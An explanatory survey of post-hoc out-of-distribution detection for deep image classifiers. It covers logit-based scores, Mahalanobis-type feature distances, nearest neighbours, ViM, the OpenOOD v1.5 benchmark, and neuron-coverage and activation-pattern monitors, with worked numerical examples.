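# Neuron activation coverage and out-of-distribution detection in deep classifiers

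## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

An image classifier assigns every image one label from a fixed list, which comes from the training data and normally has no entry for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured what happens when an image fits none of the labels. They trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it misread fewer than 2% of the digits held back for testing. Then they gave it printed letters. The network labelled every letter as a digit, and its confidence (the probability it assigned to the chosen digit) averaged 92%. Its average confidence was 91% on random noise, but only 86% on real digits that it misread.

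Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's label for them. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from a different distribution are OOD, and in most benchmarks these are images of classes the classifier has no label for. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) give the example of a model trained on certain skin lesions. In a clinic, it will also receive photographs of other skin conditions and of skin without lesions. If a detector flags those photographs, a doctor can look at them instead.

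Much of the research concerns post-hoc detectors, which work on a trained classifier without changing how it is trained. These detectors rely almost entirely on the numbers that the network computes as it classifies an input.

### From image to label

A deep network is a stack of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a simple function. Its output for a given input is called its activation. The most common function is the ReLU, max(0, a), which replaces negative values with zero, so a ReLU neuron's activation is zero or positive, with no upper limit.

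It helps to cut the network in two just before its last layer. Everything before the cut is the feature extractor. It turns an image x into a feature vector h(x), the list of activations in the penultimate (second-to-last) layer. In the ResNet-18 that Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, trained on small images, this list has 512 entries. The last layer is linear and computes

f(x) = Wᵀh(x) + b

where W holds one weight for each pair of neuron and class, and b holds one constant per class. The results are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1: the probability of class k is exp(f_k) divided by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes j. The class with the largest probability becomes the label.

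The exponential in the softmax explains much of the overconfidence. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives the leading class 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that small changes in the logits can therefore change the probabilities a lot, and that an OOD input rarely produces an even spread. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −3, because only the gap matters. The energy score, which is computed from all the logits, keeps the overall level. The Mahalanobis score measures how far h(x) lies from the feature vectors of the training classes, without using the logits.

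### A score and a threshold

A detector of this kind consists of a score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs, and a threshold λ. It accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means unfamiliar.) Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as their score. This score can work even with a confidence of 92% on letters, because a detector only needs the letters to score lower than the digits. In their test, a digit outscored a letter about 85% of the time.

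That last number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the main measure in this field. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

Suppose that a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and that a detector gives these invented scores to ten images:

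| Image | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | ID | 9.1 |
| Dog | ID | 8.4 |
| Dog | ID | 7.7 |
| Cat | ID | 7.0 |
| Fox | OOD | 6.8 |
| Rabbit | OOD | 5.1 |
| Cat in poor light | ID | 4.2 |
| Truck | OOD | 3.9 |
| Airplane | OOD | 2.5 |
| Handwritten digit | OOD | 1.3 |

Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The top four ID images each rank above all five OOD images, which gives 20 pairs. The cat in poor light ranks above the truck, the airplane and the digit, which adds 3 more. The AUROC is 23/25, or 92%.

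The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 4.2. The detector then also accepts the fox and the rabbit, two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the cat in poor light had scored 2.0 instead of 4.2, the AUROC would fall from 92% to 84%, but FPR95 would double from 40% to 80%, because the truck and the airplane would also pass the threshold.

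FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers disagree on which class is "positive". The definition above treats ID as positive, as *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) does, but other papers treat OOD as positive. The choice doesn't affect the AUROC, but with OOD as positive, FPR95 becomes the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the table, catching all five OOD images means flagging everything up to 6.8, which includes one in five ID images, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 20% rather than 40%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, and some papers that state neither. The ID-positive version seems more useful because its threshold depends only on ID images, which the builder of a classifier has. The other version needs a new threshold for every OOD dataset, and nobody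 running a real system could supply that.

A detector can have a high AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, and still accept many unfamiliar images at a fixed threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector based on an adjusted softmax probability, on a classifier for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, ODIN also accepted about 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs, and 11% of those from LSUN, a set of scenes. It accepted 51% of the images from SVHN, which shows house numbers, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 90%.

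### New classes and new appearances

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual division between two ways an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier never learned, such as an airplane given to a cat-dog classifier, so no available label is right. Under covariate shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier learned, and a correct label still exists, but its appearance has changed, such as in a noisy photograph, a cartoon cat, or an image from a different hospital's scanner.

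Most users would prefer that a classifier label a blurred dog "dog" rather than raise an alarm. Li and colleagues note that designers build networks to ignore changes such as blur, so a detector that flags these changes using the same network's predictions works against that design. Standard OOD detection therefore means detecting semantic shift.

Researchers divide semantically shifted inputs into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. In the table above, the fox and the rabbit are near-OOD for a cat-dog classifier, and the truck, the airplane and the digit are far-OOD. The AUROC is 80% on the near-OOD images and 100% on the far-OOD images, so the overall 92% depends on both the detector and the mix of near-OOD and far-OOD images.

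### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

For years nearly every paper chose its own mix. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, charted the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets. Some papers had even tuned their detectors on the OOD images they later used for testing. OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the datasets and the procedure. It has four standard benchmarks, each built around one ID set:

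| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
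| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes so that experiments need less compute. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, while NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. A detector's near-OOD result is the unweighted average of its AUROCs on the two near sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard. The far-OOD result averages the AUROCs on the far sets in the same way.

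"Near" and "far" have slightly different meanings in the two halves of the table. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far sets show digits, textures and scenes. Sorting by content is ambiguous with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so there they labelled a set near if existing detectors performed poorly on it. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because of how the sets were chosen. The CIFAR benchmarks don't have this circularity, and their results are less consistent. Nearly all post-hoc detectors have a lower AUROC on the near sets for CIFAR-10, but several score slightly higher on the near sets for CIFAR-100, including the largest softmax probability (80% on near sets and 78% on far sets).

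Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the level at which to clip activations. The benchmark sets aside validation images for this. The ID validation images are 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images, or 5,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and the rest form the ID test set. The OOD validation images come from classes that do not appear among the OOD test images. For ImageNet, they all come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD source, so the chosen settings may suit far-OOD inputs better than near-OOD ones.

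Errors in both the OOD and ID test sets distort the results. If an OOD set contains images of ID classes, a detector that rightly accepts them is scored as wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. ID sets can also contain images that belong to no ID class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had been unable to place in any class, and confirmed that 655 of them show something outside all 1,000 classes. One was a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". These images are only 1.3% of the validation set, but FPR95 allows a detector to reject only 5% of ID images, and a detector that correctly rejected all 655 would use up about a quarter of that 5%.

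OpenOOD v1.5 also has a full-spectrum setting, which adds covariate-shifted images of the known classes to the ID test set. The detector must accept these images, which come from ImageNet-C (15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity), ImageNet-R (the same classes in other visual styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected sample). The OOD sets stay the same. On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC in this setting, so their scores evidently respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

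The benchmark is still the common reference. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes its test sets from the benchmark, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses the benchmark's near and far splits and adds a third group, extreme-OOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 models and reports results separately for near, far, extreme and synthetic OOD images.

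### The hypothesis about neurons

The largest softmax probability is a single number, and the activations used to compute it may hold more information. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that the average activation was nearly the same across neurons for ImageNet images. For nature photographs from iNaturalist, it varied widely, and some neurons had much higher averages than the rest. They found a similar pattern on other OOD datasets.

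Liu and colleagues generalized this kind of observation using an idea from software testing, that the parts of a program that tests rarely run are the most likely to contain undetected bugs. Their hypothesis is that training data put each neuron in some activation states often and in others almost never, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce the rare ones. A method might define a neuron's activation state as whether it is on or off, as its raw activation, or as its activation weighted by its effect on the output.

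This kind of detector works only if new ID images mostly stay within the common states and OOD images leave them. Training doesn't guarantee that OOD images will leave, because it only teaches the network to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that an airplane may happen to have the same features that separate cats from dogs. Its activations could then look ordinary. This would probably happen more often with the fox than with the handwritten digit.

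## Scores computed from logits and from feature distances

Post-hoc detectors that predate neuron coverage mostly compute their scores from the K logits f_1, …, f_K or from the feature vector h(x). In every formula below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

### Three scores from the logits

The baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel is the largest softmax probability:

S_softmax(x) = max_k exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

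Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the normalization and using the maximum logit:

S_maxlogit(x) = max_k f_k

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which keeps the softmax's denominator and takes its logarithm:

S_energy(x) = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

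(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity, so unfamiliar inputs have high energy. The full formula also has a temperature, which equals 1 here.)

Three invented logit vectors for a three-class classifier show how the scores differ:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 97.6% | 5 | 5.02 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 97.6% | 1 | 1.02 |
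| (5, 5, 0) | 49.8% | 5 | 5.70 |

The second vector is the first with 4 subtracted from every logit. This shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy score by 4. Liu, Owens and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, where a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

They also derive an identity that connects the three scores:

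log S_softmax(x) = S_maxlogit(x) − S_energy(x)

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal.

The third vector might come from a photograph of a dog that fits two similar breeds equally well. Its softmax probability is only 50%, even though the image is familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argue that this happens often when a classifier has hundreds of overlapping classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replacing the softmax probability with the maximum logit raised the AUROC on Textures from 80% to 87%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%, which fits their explanation.

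The energy score is at least the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of classes (log K is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand). The two scores therefore often rank images similarly.

For an image of class y, the usual training loss equals S_energy(x) − f_y, so each training step pushes the correct logit up and the others down. Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that the correct logit dominates the sum, so training raises the energy score of training images. Their further claim that the score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs seems too strong, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. A network could add any amount to all the logits of an image without changing the loss, and the loss never requires OOD images to have lower logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on plant disease images, similarly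 warns that the energy gap may not be optimal in a model trained without regard to OOD inputs.

The gap is often useful anyway. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets and found that switching from softmax to energy scores reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and AUROC on Textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Most of the improvement was evidently near the 95% threshold rather than across the whole ranking.

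Activation shaping methods edit the activations and then apply a logit-based score, as Guglielmo and Masana (2026) describe in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### From logits to distances

Logits are a compressed summary of the features. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 activations into 10 logits, so the feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier demonstration in which researchers altered images drastically while changing their features almost entirely in these directions. The altered images looked like none of the training images, but the classifier remained confident, and no score computed from the logits could have detected them.

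Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring distance in the feature space instead. Their method has four steps:

1. For each class c, average the feature vectors of its training images to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these deviations. It records how much each neuron varies within classes and how pairs of neurons vary together.
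3. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class: d_c² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).
4. Use the distance to the nearest class, with the sign reversed: S(x) = −min_c d_c².

This score follows from assuming that the feature vectors of each class are Gaussian, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance Σ. The log density of class c at h(x) is then −d_c²/2 plus a constant, which is the same for every class because they share Σ. The nearest class is therefore the one under which h(x) has the highest density.

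Two neurons are enough to show what the covariance contributes. Suppose that, after subtracting the class mean, each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. For deviations a and b, the squared distance is

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

At (1, 1) this is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. At (1, −1) it is 3.8/0.19, or 20. At both points each neuron is one standard deviation from its mean, which is ordinary. But the two neurons normally rise and fall together, and at (1, −1) they have moved in opposite directions. If the features are Gaussian, about 59% of the class lies farther out than (1, 1), and only about one image in 22,000 lies farther out than (1, −1).

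Lee and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by pointing to the classifier's last layer. Expanding the squared distance gives

d_c² = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The result is a softmax of linear functions of h, which is the form of an ordinary last layer. That form is consistent with Gaussian features but doesn't establish them, because other feature distributions lead to it too. The distance retains hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which doesn't help choose between classes but grows as h moves away from all of them.

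Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean and matched the accuracy of the original softmax classifier. This suggests that the means and the covariance summarize the classes well. It is weaker evidence that the detector works, because the detector depends on how the features behave far from the means.

With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45%, against 68% for the softmax probability. Slightly changing the input image to raise its score and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers reduced the FPR95 to 4%. The 4% figure deserves some caution because Zhang and colleagues list this work among those that chose their settings using test images. Later researchers have mostly kept only the penultimate-layer distance.

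### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Writing the Mahalanobis score as a sum over directions makes one of its weaknesses easier to see. d² is the sum, over the eigenvectors of Σ, of the squared deviation along each eigenvector divided by the variance in that direction. In the two-neuron example, the variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). Both points have a squared length of 2, so dividing by these variances gives 1.05 and 20 again.

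Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined how much each direction in feature space contributes to the Mahalanobis distance for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Along the 120 directions of largest variance, OOD images had clearly larger distances than ID images. Along the remaining directions, the average distances were similar for ID and OOD images, but these directions contributed a large part of the total distance.

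Uninformative directions make OOD images harder to detect because their random variation adds up. If 500 of them each contribute the square of a standard normal variable, they add 500 to the distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. That variation could easily mask an OOD image whose informative directions add only an extra 20.

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and to subtract the squared distance d_0² to it:

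S(x) = −min_c (d_c² − d_0²)

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian have the same variance, so their contributions cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall Gaussian is wider because it includes the spread between class means, so its term subtracts much less. Up to a factor and a constant, the result is a log likelihood ratio that measures how much better the best class's Gaussian fits h(x) than the overall Gaussian does.

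The relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier from 74.9% to 81.0%. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose from 88.5% to 89.7%. The plain softmax probability scored 80.1% and 89.3% in the same tests, so the relative distance beat it by less than one percentage point. The improvement over the original distance also depends on the network. For a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the original distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had left few uninformative directions to remove.

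The cancellation also means that an input that is unusual only in directions that all classes share gets no penalty, however extreme it is. This weakness should matter more for far-OOD inputs than for the near-OOD inputs that the method targets.

### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the original Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. At the usual threshold, it accepted 58% of the near-OOD images in NINCO as in-distribution with SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31% with a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%).

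Müller and Hein traced the difference to the norm (length) of the feature vector. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, and if each class were Gaussian in that many dimensions, images of the same class would have nearly equal norms. Samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians had this narrow spread, but the norms of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes. Individual classes also departed from the shared covariance, with a measured mismatch of 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the other transformer.

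In SwinV2-B, images with small feature norms got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein confirmed this by scaling only the OOD feature vectors. The detector rejected every OOD image when the vectors were twice their original length and accepted every one when they were about half. It even accepted a feature vector of all zeros, which should not happen if the classes formed tight clusters around their means. This is probably because classes with large norms inflate the shared covariance, which shrinks distances near the origin.

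In many of the networks, NINCO images had larger norms than ImageNet images, so OOD images don't generally have small norms. The small norms tended to come from simple synthetic images, such as a single flat colour, which produce weak activations. This explains why the original score, with SwinV2-B, failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image, accepting at least 10% of each as in-distribution. Energy normally responds the other way, because shrinking h(x) also shrinks the part of the logits that depends on the image.

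Mahalanobis++ changes the Mahalanobis score only by dividing each feature vector by its norm, h(x)/‖h(x)‖, before estimating the means and covariance and before scoring a new image. Normalization made the features more nearly Gaussian, cut the mismatch in SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12, and weakened but did not remove the link between norm and score. The score no longer failed on any of the 17 kinds of synthetic image.

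The main experiment covered 44 public ImageNet models, with different architectures, sizes and training methods, and the five ImageNet OOD sets from OpenOOD. These are the mean FPR95 values over all 44 models:

| Score | All five OOD sets | Near-OOD sets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
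| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 53.3% | 43.2% |

Normalization improved the original score on 41 of the 44 models. For SwinV2-B, the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the same recipe, and their feature norms already varied little, so the exceptions mostly support the explanation. Once the features are normalized, subtracting the overall Gaussian no longer helps on average, even on near-OOD images. With either Mahalanobis++ score, the detector still accepts more than half of those images as in-distribution.

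*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate comparison of detectors on two CIFAR-100 networks and three ImageNet networks. Normalization raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score in all five settings. The average rose from 74.5% to 83.6%, compared with 80.6% for the energy score.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

A detector can drop the Gaussian assumption if it causes trouble. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested each class's features for normality, and the features failed. Their detector stores the normalized feature vector of every training image. For a new image, it finds the k-th closest stored vector and uses the negative distance to it as the score. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a single odd training image can't give an OOD input a high score.

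On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour method averaged an FPR95 of 29% over five OOD sets, against 38% for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score. Mahalanobis was better on three of the sets, including SVHN (9% against 28%), but much worse on the other two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding the Gaussian, because the nearest-neighbour method also normalizes the features and the Mahalanobis score does not. Müller and Hein's results suggest that normalization matters more. Across their 44 models, nearest neighbours averaged an FPR95 of 48.9%, much worse than Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the features but keeps the Gaussian.

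Nearest-neighbour scoring can also do worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 44.8% in Yang and colleagues' test on an ImageNet vision transformer. They attribute this to hubness, a high-dimensional effect in which a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so that OOD inputs appear close to the training data.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a feature score with a logit score. Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer needs no constant b. They then find the principal subspace, the set of directions in which the training features are largest. The residual r(x) is the part of the feature vector outside that subspace, and it should be small for ID images. The score is

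S(x) = S_energy(x) − α‖r(x)‖

The constant α scales the residual so that its average over training images equals the average maximum logit. The name comes from an equivalent form where α‖r(x)‖ is the logit of an imaginary extra class, "OOD", and the detector uses the softmax probability of that class as its score. ViM needs training features but no labels, while the Mahalanobis score needs both.

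The residual supplies information that the logits may lack, but it does not indicate which class an image resembles. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why the residual alone did worse on iNaturalist, where the differences between classes are subtle. The residual also leaves out the directions of largest variation, the kind of directions in which Ren and colleagues found their near-OOD signal. We would therefore expect ViM to improve on energy mainly for far-OOD images, and Müller and Hein's figures clearly show this. Over the 44 models, ViM's mean FPR95 was about 28% on the far sets, compared with 46% for energy, but the two were almost equal on the near sets (63% and 64%).

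CORE, the detector proposed by Yang and colleagues, tries to restore information about the class. It removes the component of h(x) along the predicted class's weight vector, then checks whether the remainder points in the direction typical of that class. Adding the result of this check to the energy score gave an average AUROC of 84.9% across their five settings, slightly above Mahalanobis++.

### Neurons together and neurons one at a time

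In the two-neuron example, a detector that rates each neuron separately and then averages the ratings gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score, because a Gaussian neuron is as likely to be near −1 as near 1. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the two points, however, differ by a factor of 19.

Looking at several layers can recover some of this. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes the difference between the two activations, without a ReLU. Its variance on training data is 0.2, and at (1, −1) its value is 2, about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean. A per-neuron detector would then flag the input. But this works only if training produced such a neuron, and nothing in training favors one unless the difference helps to classify images.

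An advantage of per-neuron scores is that they can record the shape of each neuron's distribution. For example, a neuron might be near 0 for half the images of a class and near 4 for the other half, and almost never in between. Its mean is then 2 and its variance is 4. An input that puts this neuron at 2 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, so it looks more typical than any of the training images, which are all at a distance of about 1. Counting how often the training data produced each value would show that 2 is rare.

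Histograms also take less computation than a covariance matrix. For 1,024 neurons, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate and must then be inverted, while histograms with 50 intervals per neuron need 51,200 counts and no inversion.

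## On/off activation patterns and the idea of coverage

Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) looked for an equivalent for neural networks. Counting lines of code doesn't work, because a network runs the same code on every input. In most of the networks they examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

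### Two measures of coverage

Neuron coverage, as Pei and colleagues define it, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in a test set T:

coverage(T) = (number of neurons above t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

(The formula in the paper has "for all x", but the algorithm counts a neuron as covered as soon as one input activates it.) They then altered images step by step to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive, and to make similar networks disagree. This exposed thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, slightly darkening a road scene made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

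With a threshold of 0, activations of 0.1 and 50 count the same. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) proposed finer measures based on each neuron's range, which runs from its lowest to its highest activation on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, each neuron's range is divided into k equal sections, and coverage is the share of all sections that the test set reaches. Boundary coverage is the share of outer regions that the test set reaches, where each neuron has one region below its range and one above.

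Suppose that a network has three neurons, that each ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and that k is 5. A test set contains three inputs:

| Test input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

Neurons A and C exceed a threshold of 0, so neuron coverage is 2/3, or 67%. Neuron A reaches two sections (0–2 and 6–8), B reaches one (0–2) and C reaches two (2–4 and 4–6). Together they reach 5 of 15 sections, so 5-multisection coverage is 33%. C's output of 12 is above its range and falls in one of the six outer regions, so boundary coverage is 17%.

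### From test sets to single inputs

A tester wants a set of inputs to put the network in as many states as possible, so the 12 counts as a success because training never produced that state. A detector checks whether a single new input stays within the fixed set of states that the training data reached, so it treats the same 12 as a warning.

Familiar inputs also leave the training range sometimes. If 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same distribution, the largest of a neuron's 70,000 activations will belong to a test image one time in seven, or 14%. Ma and colleagues found that the MNIST test images exceeded the training maximum in 13.5% of the neurons of one network and 14.9% of another, which is about what chance predicts. The figure was 38.5% in a third network, but that one has only 52 neurons. A single familiar image has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of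 exceeding a given neuron's training maximum, so an image that leaves many neurons' ranges at once is suspicious.

On/off states are much coarser than sections, so a large set of images soon covers nearly all of them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran 10,000 CIFAR-10 images through a ResNet-18. 99.9% of the neurons exceeded a threshold of 0.3 on at least one image, but the images reached only 82% of the sections when each neuron's range was divided into 1,000. A detector that only checked whether each neuron had ever been on would therefore flag almost nothing. Detectors based on on/off states have to use combinations of neurons.

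### The evidence against coverage in testing

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether higher neuron coverage makes for better tests. They started from two standard attack algorithms, which alter images slightly to cause errors, and added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. With these they generated 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set, with 64 results for each:

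| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't conclude that it is useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why earlier work had looked more promising. Adversarial examples (images altered to fool the network) occur throughout the space that the finer measures divide into cells, so the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples. Researchers still disagree about newer criteria. For example, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of them.

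None of this is direct evidence against detectors. The experiments used altered images of familiar subjects and evaluated whole test sets. A detector can work as long as OOD images reach rare states more often than ID images do, and the AUROC measures how well it uses that difference.

The critique weakens the argument Liu and colleagues borrowed from software testing, that errors are likely in states the training data rarely reached. If adversarial examples occur everywhere, the network can also mislabel inputs in well-covered states. The case for coverage-based detectors therefore has to rest on detection results rather than on the analogy with software.

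### Monitors that store patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used on/off states to check a network's decisions while it is in use. Their activation pattern is a string of bits, one for each neuron in a ReLU layer, with 1 for an activation above zero and 0 otherwise. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons in which they differ, so 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1. The method has three steps:

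1. Run the training images through the finished network and store, for each class, the patterns of the correctly classified images.
2. Add to each class's set every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a stored one.
3. For a new image, look up its pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raise a warning if it isn't there.

Separate sets for each class make sense because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) reports this pattern in three classifiers of digit images.

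Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which lookup time grows only linearly with the number of neurons. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the class's output.

They tested the method on MNIST, monitoring 40 neurons, and on German traffic signs, monitoring 21 neurons for the stop sign only. The table shows how many validation images the monitor flagged, and how many of the flagged images the network had misclassified:

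| Allowed distance γ | MNIST: flagged | MNIST: flagged images misclassified | Stop sign: flagged | Stop sign: flagged images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 10.7% | 32.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 21.9% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 7.1% | 41.2% |
| 3 | – | – | 4.6% | 54.5% |

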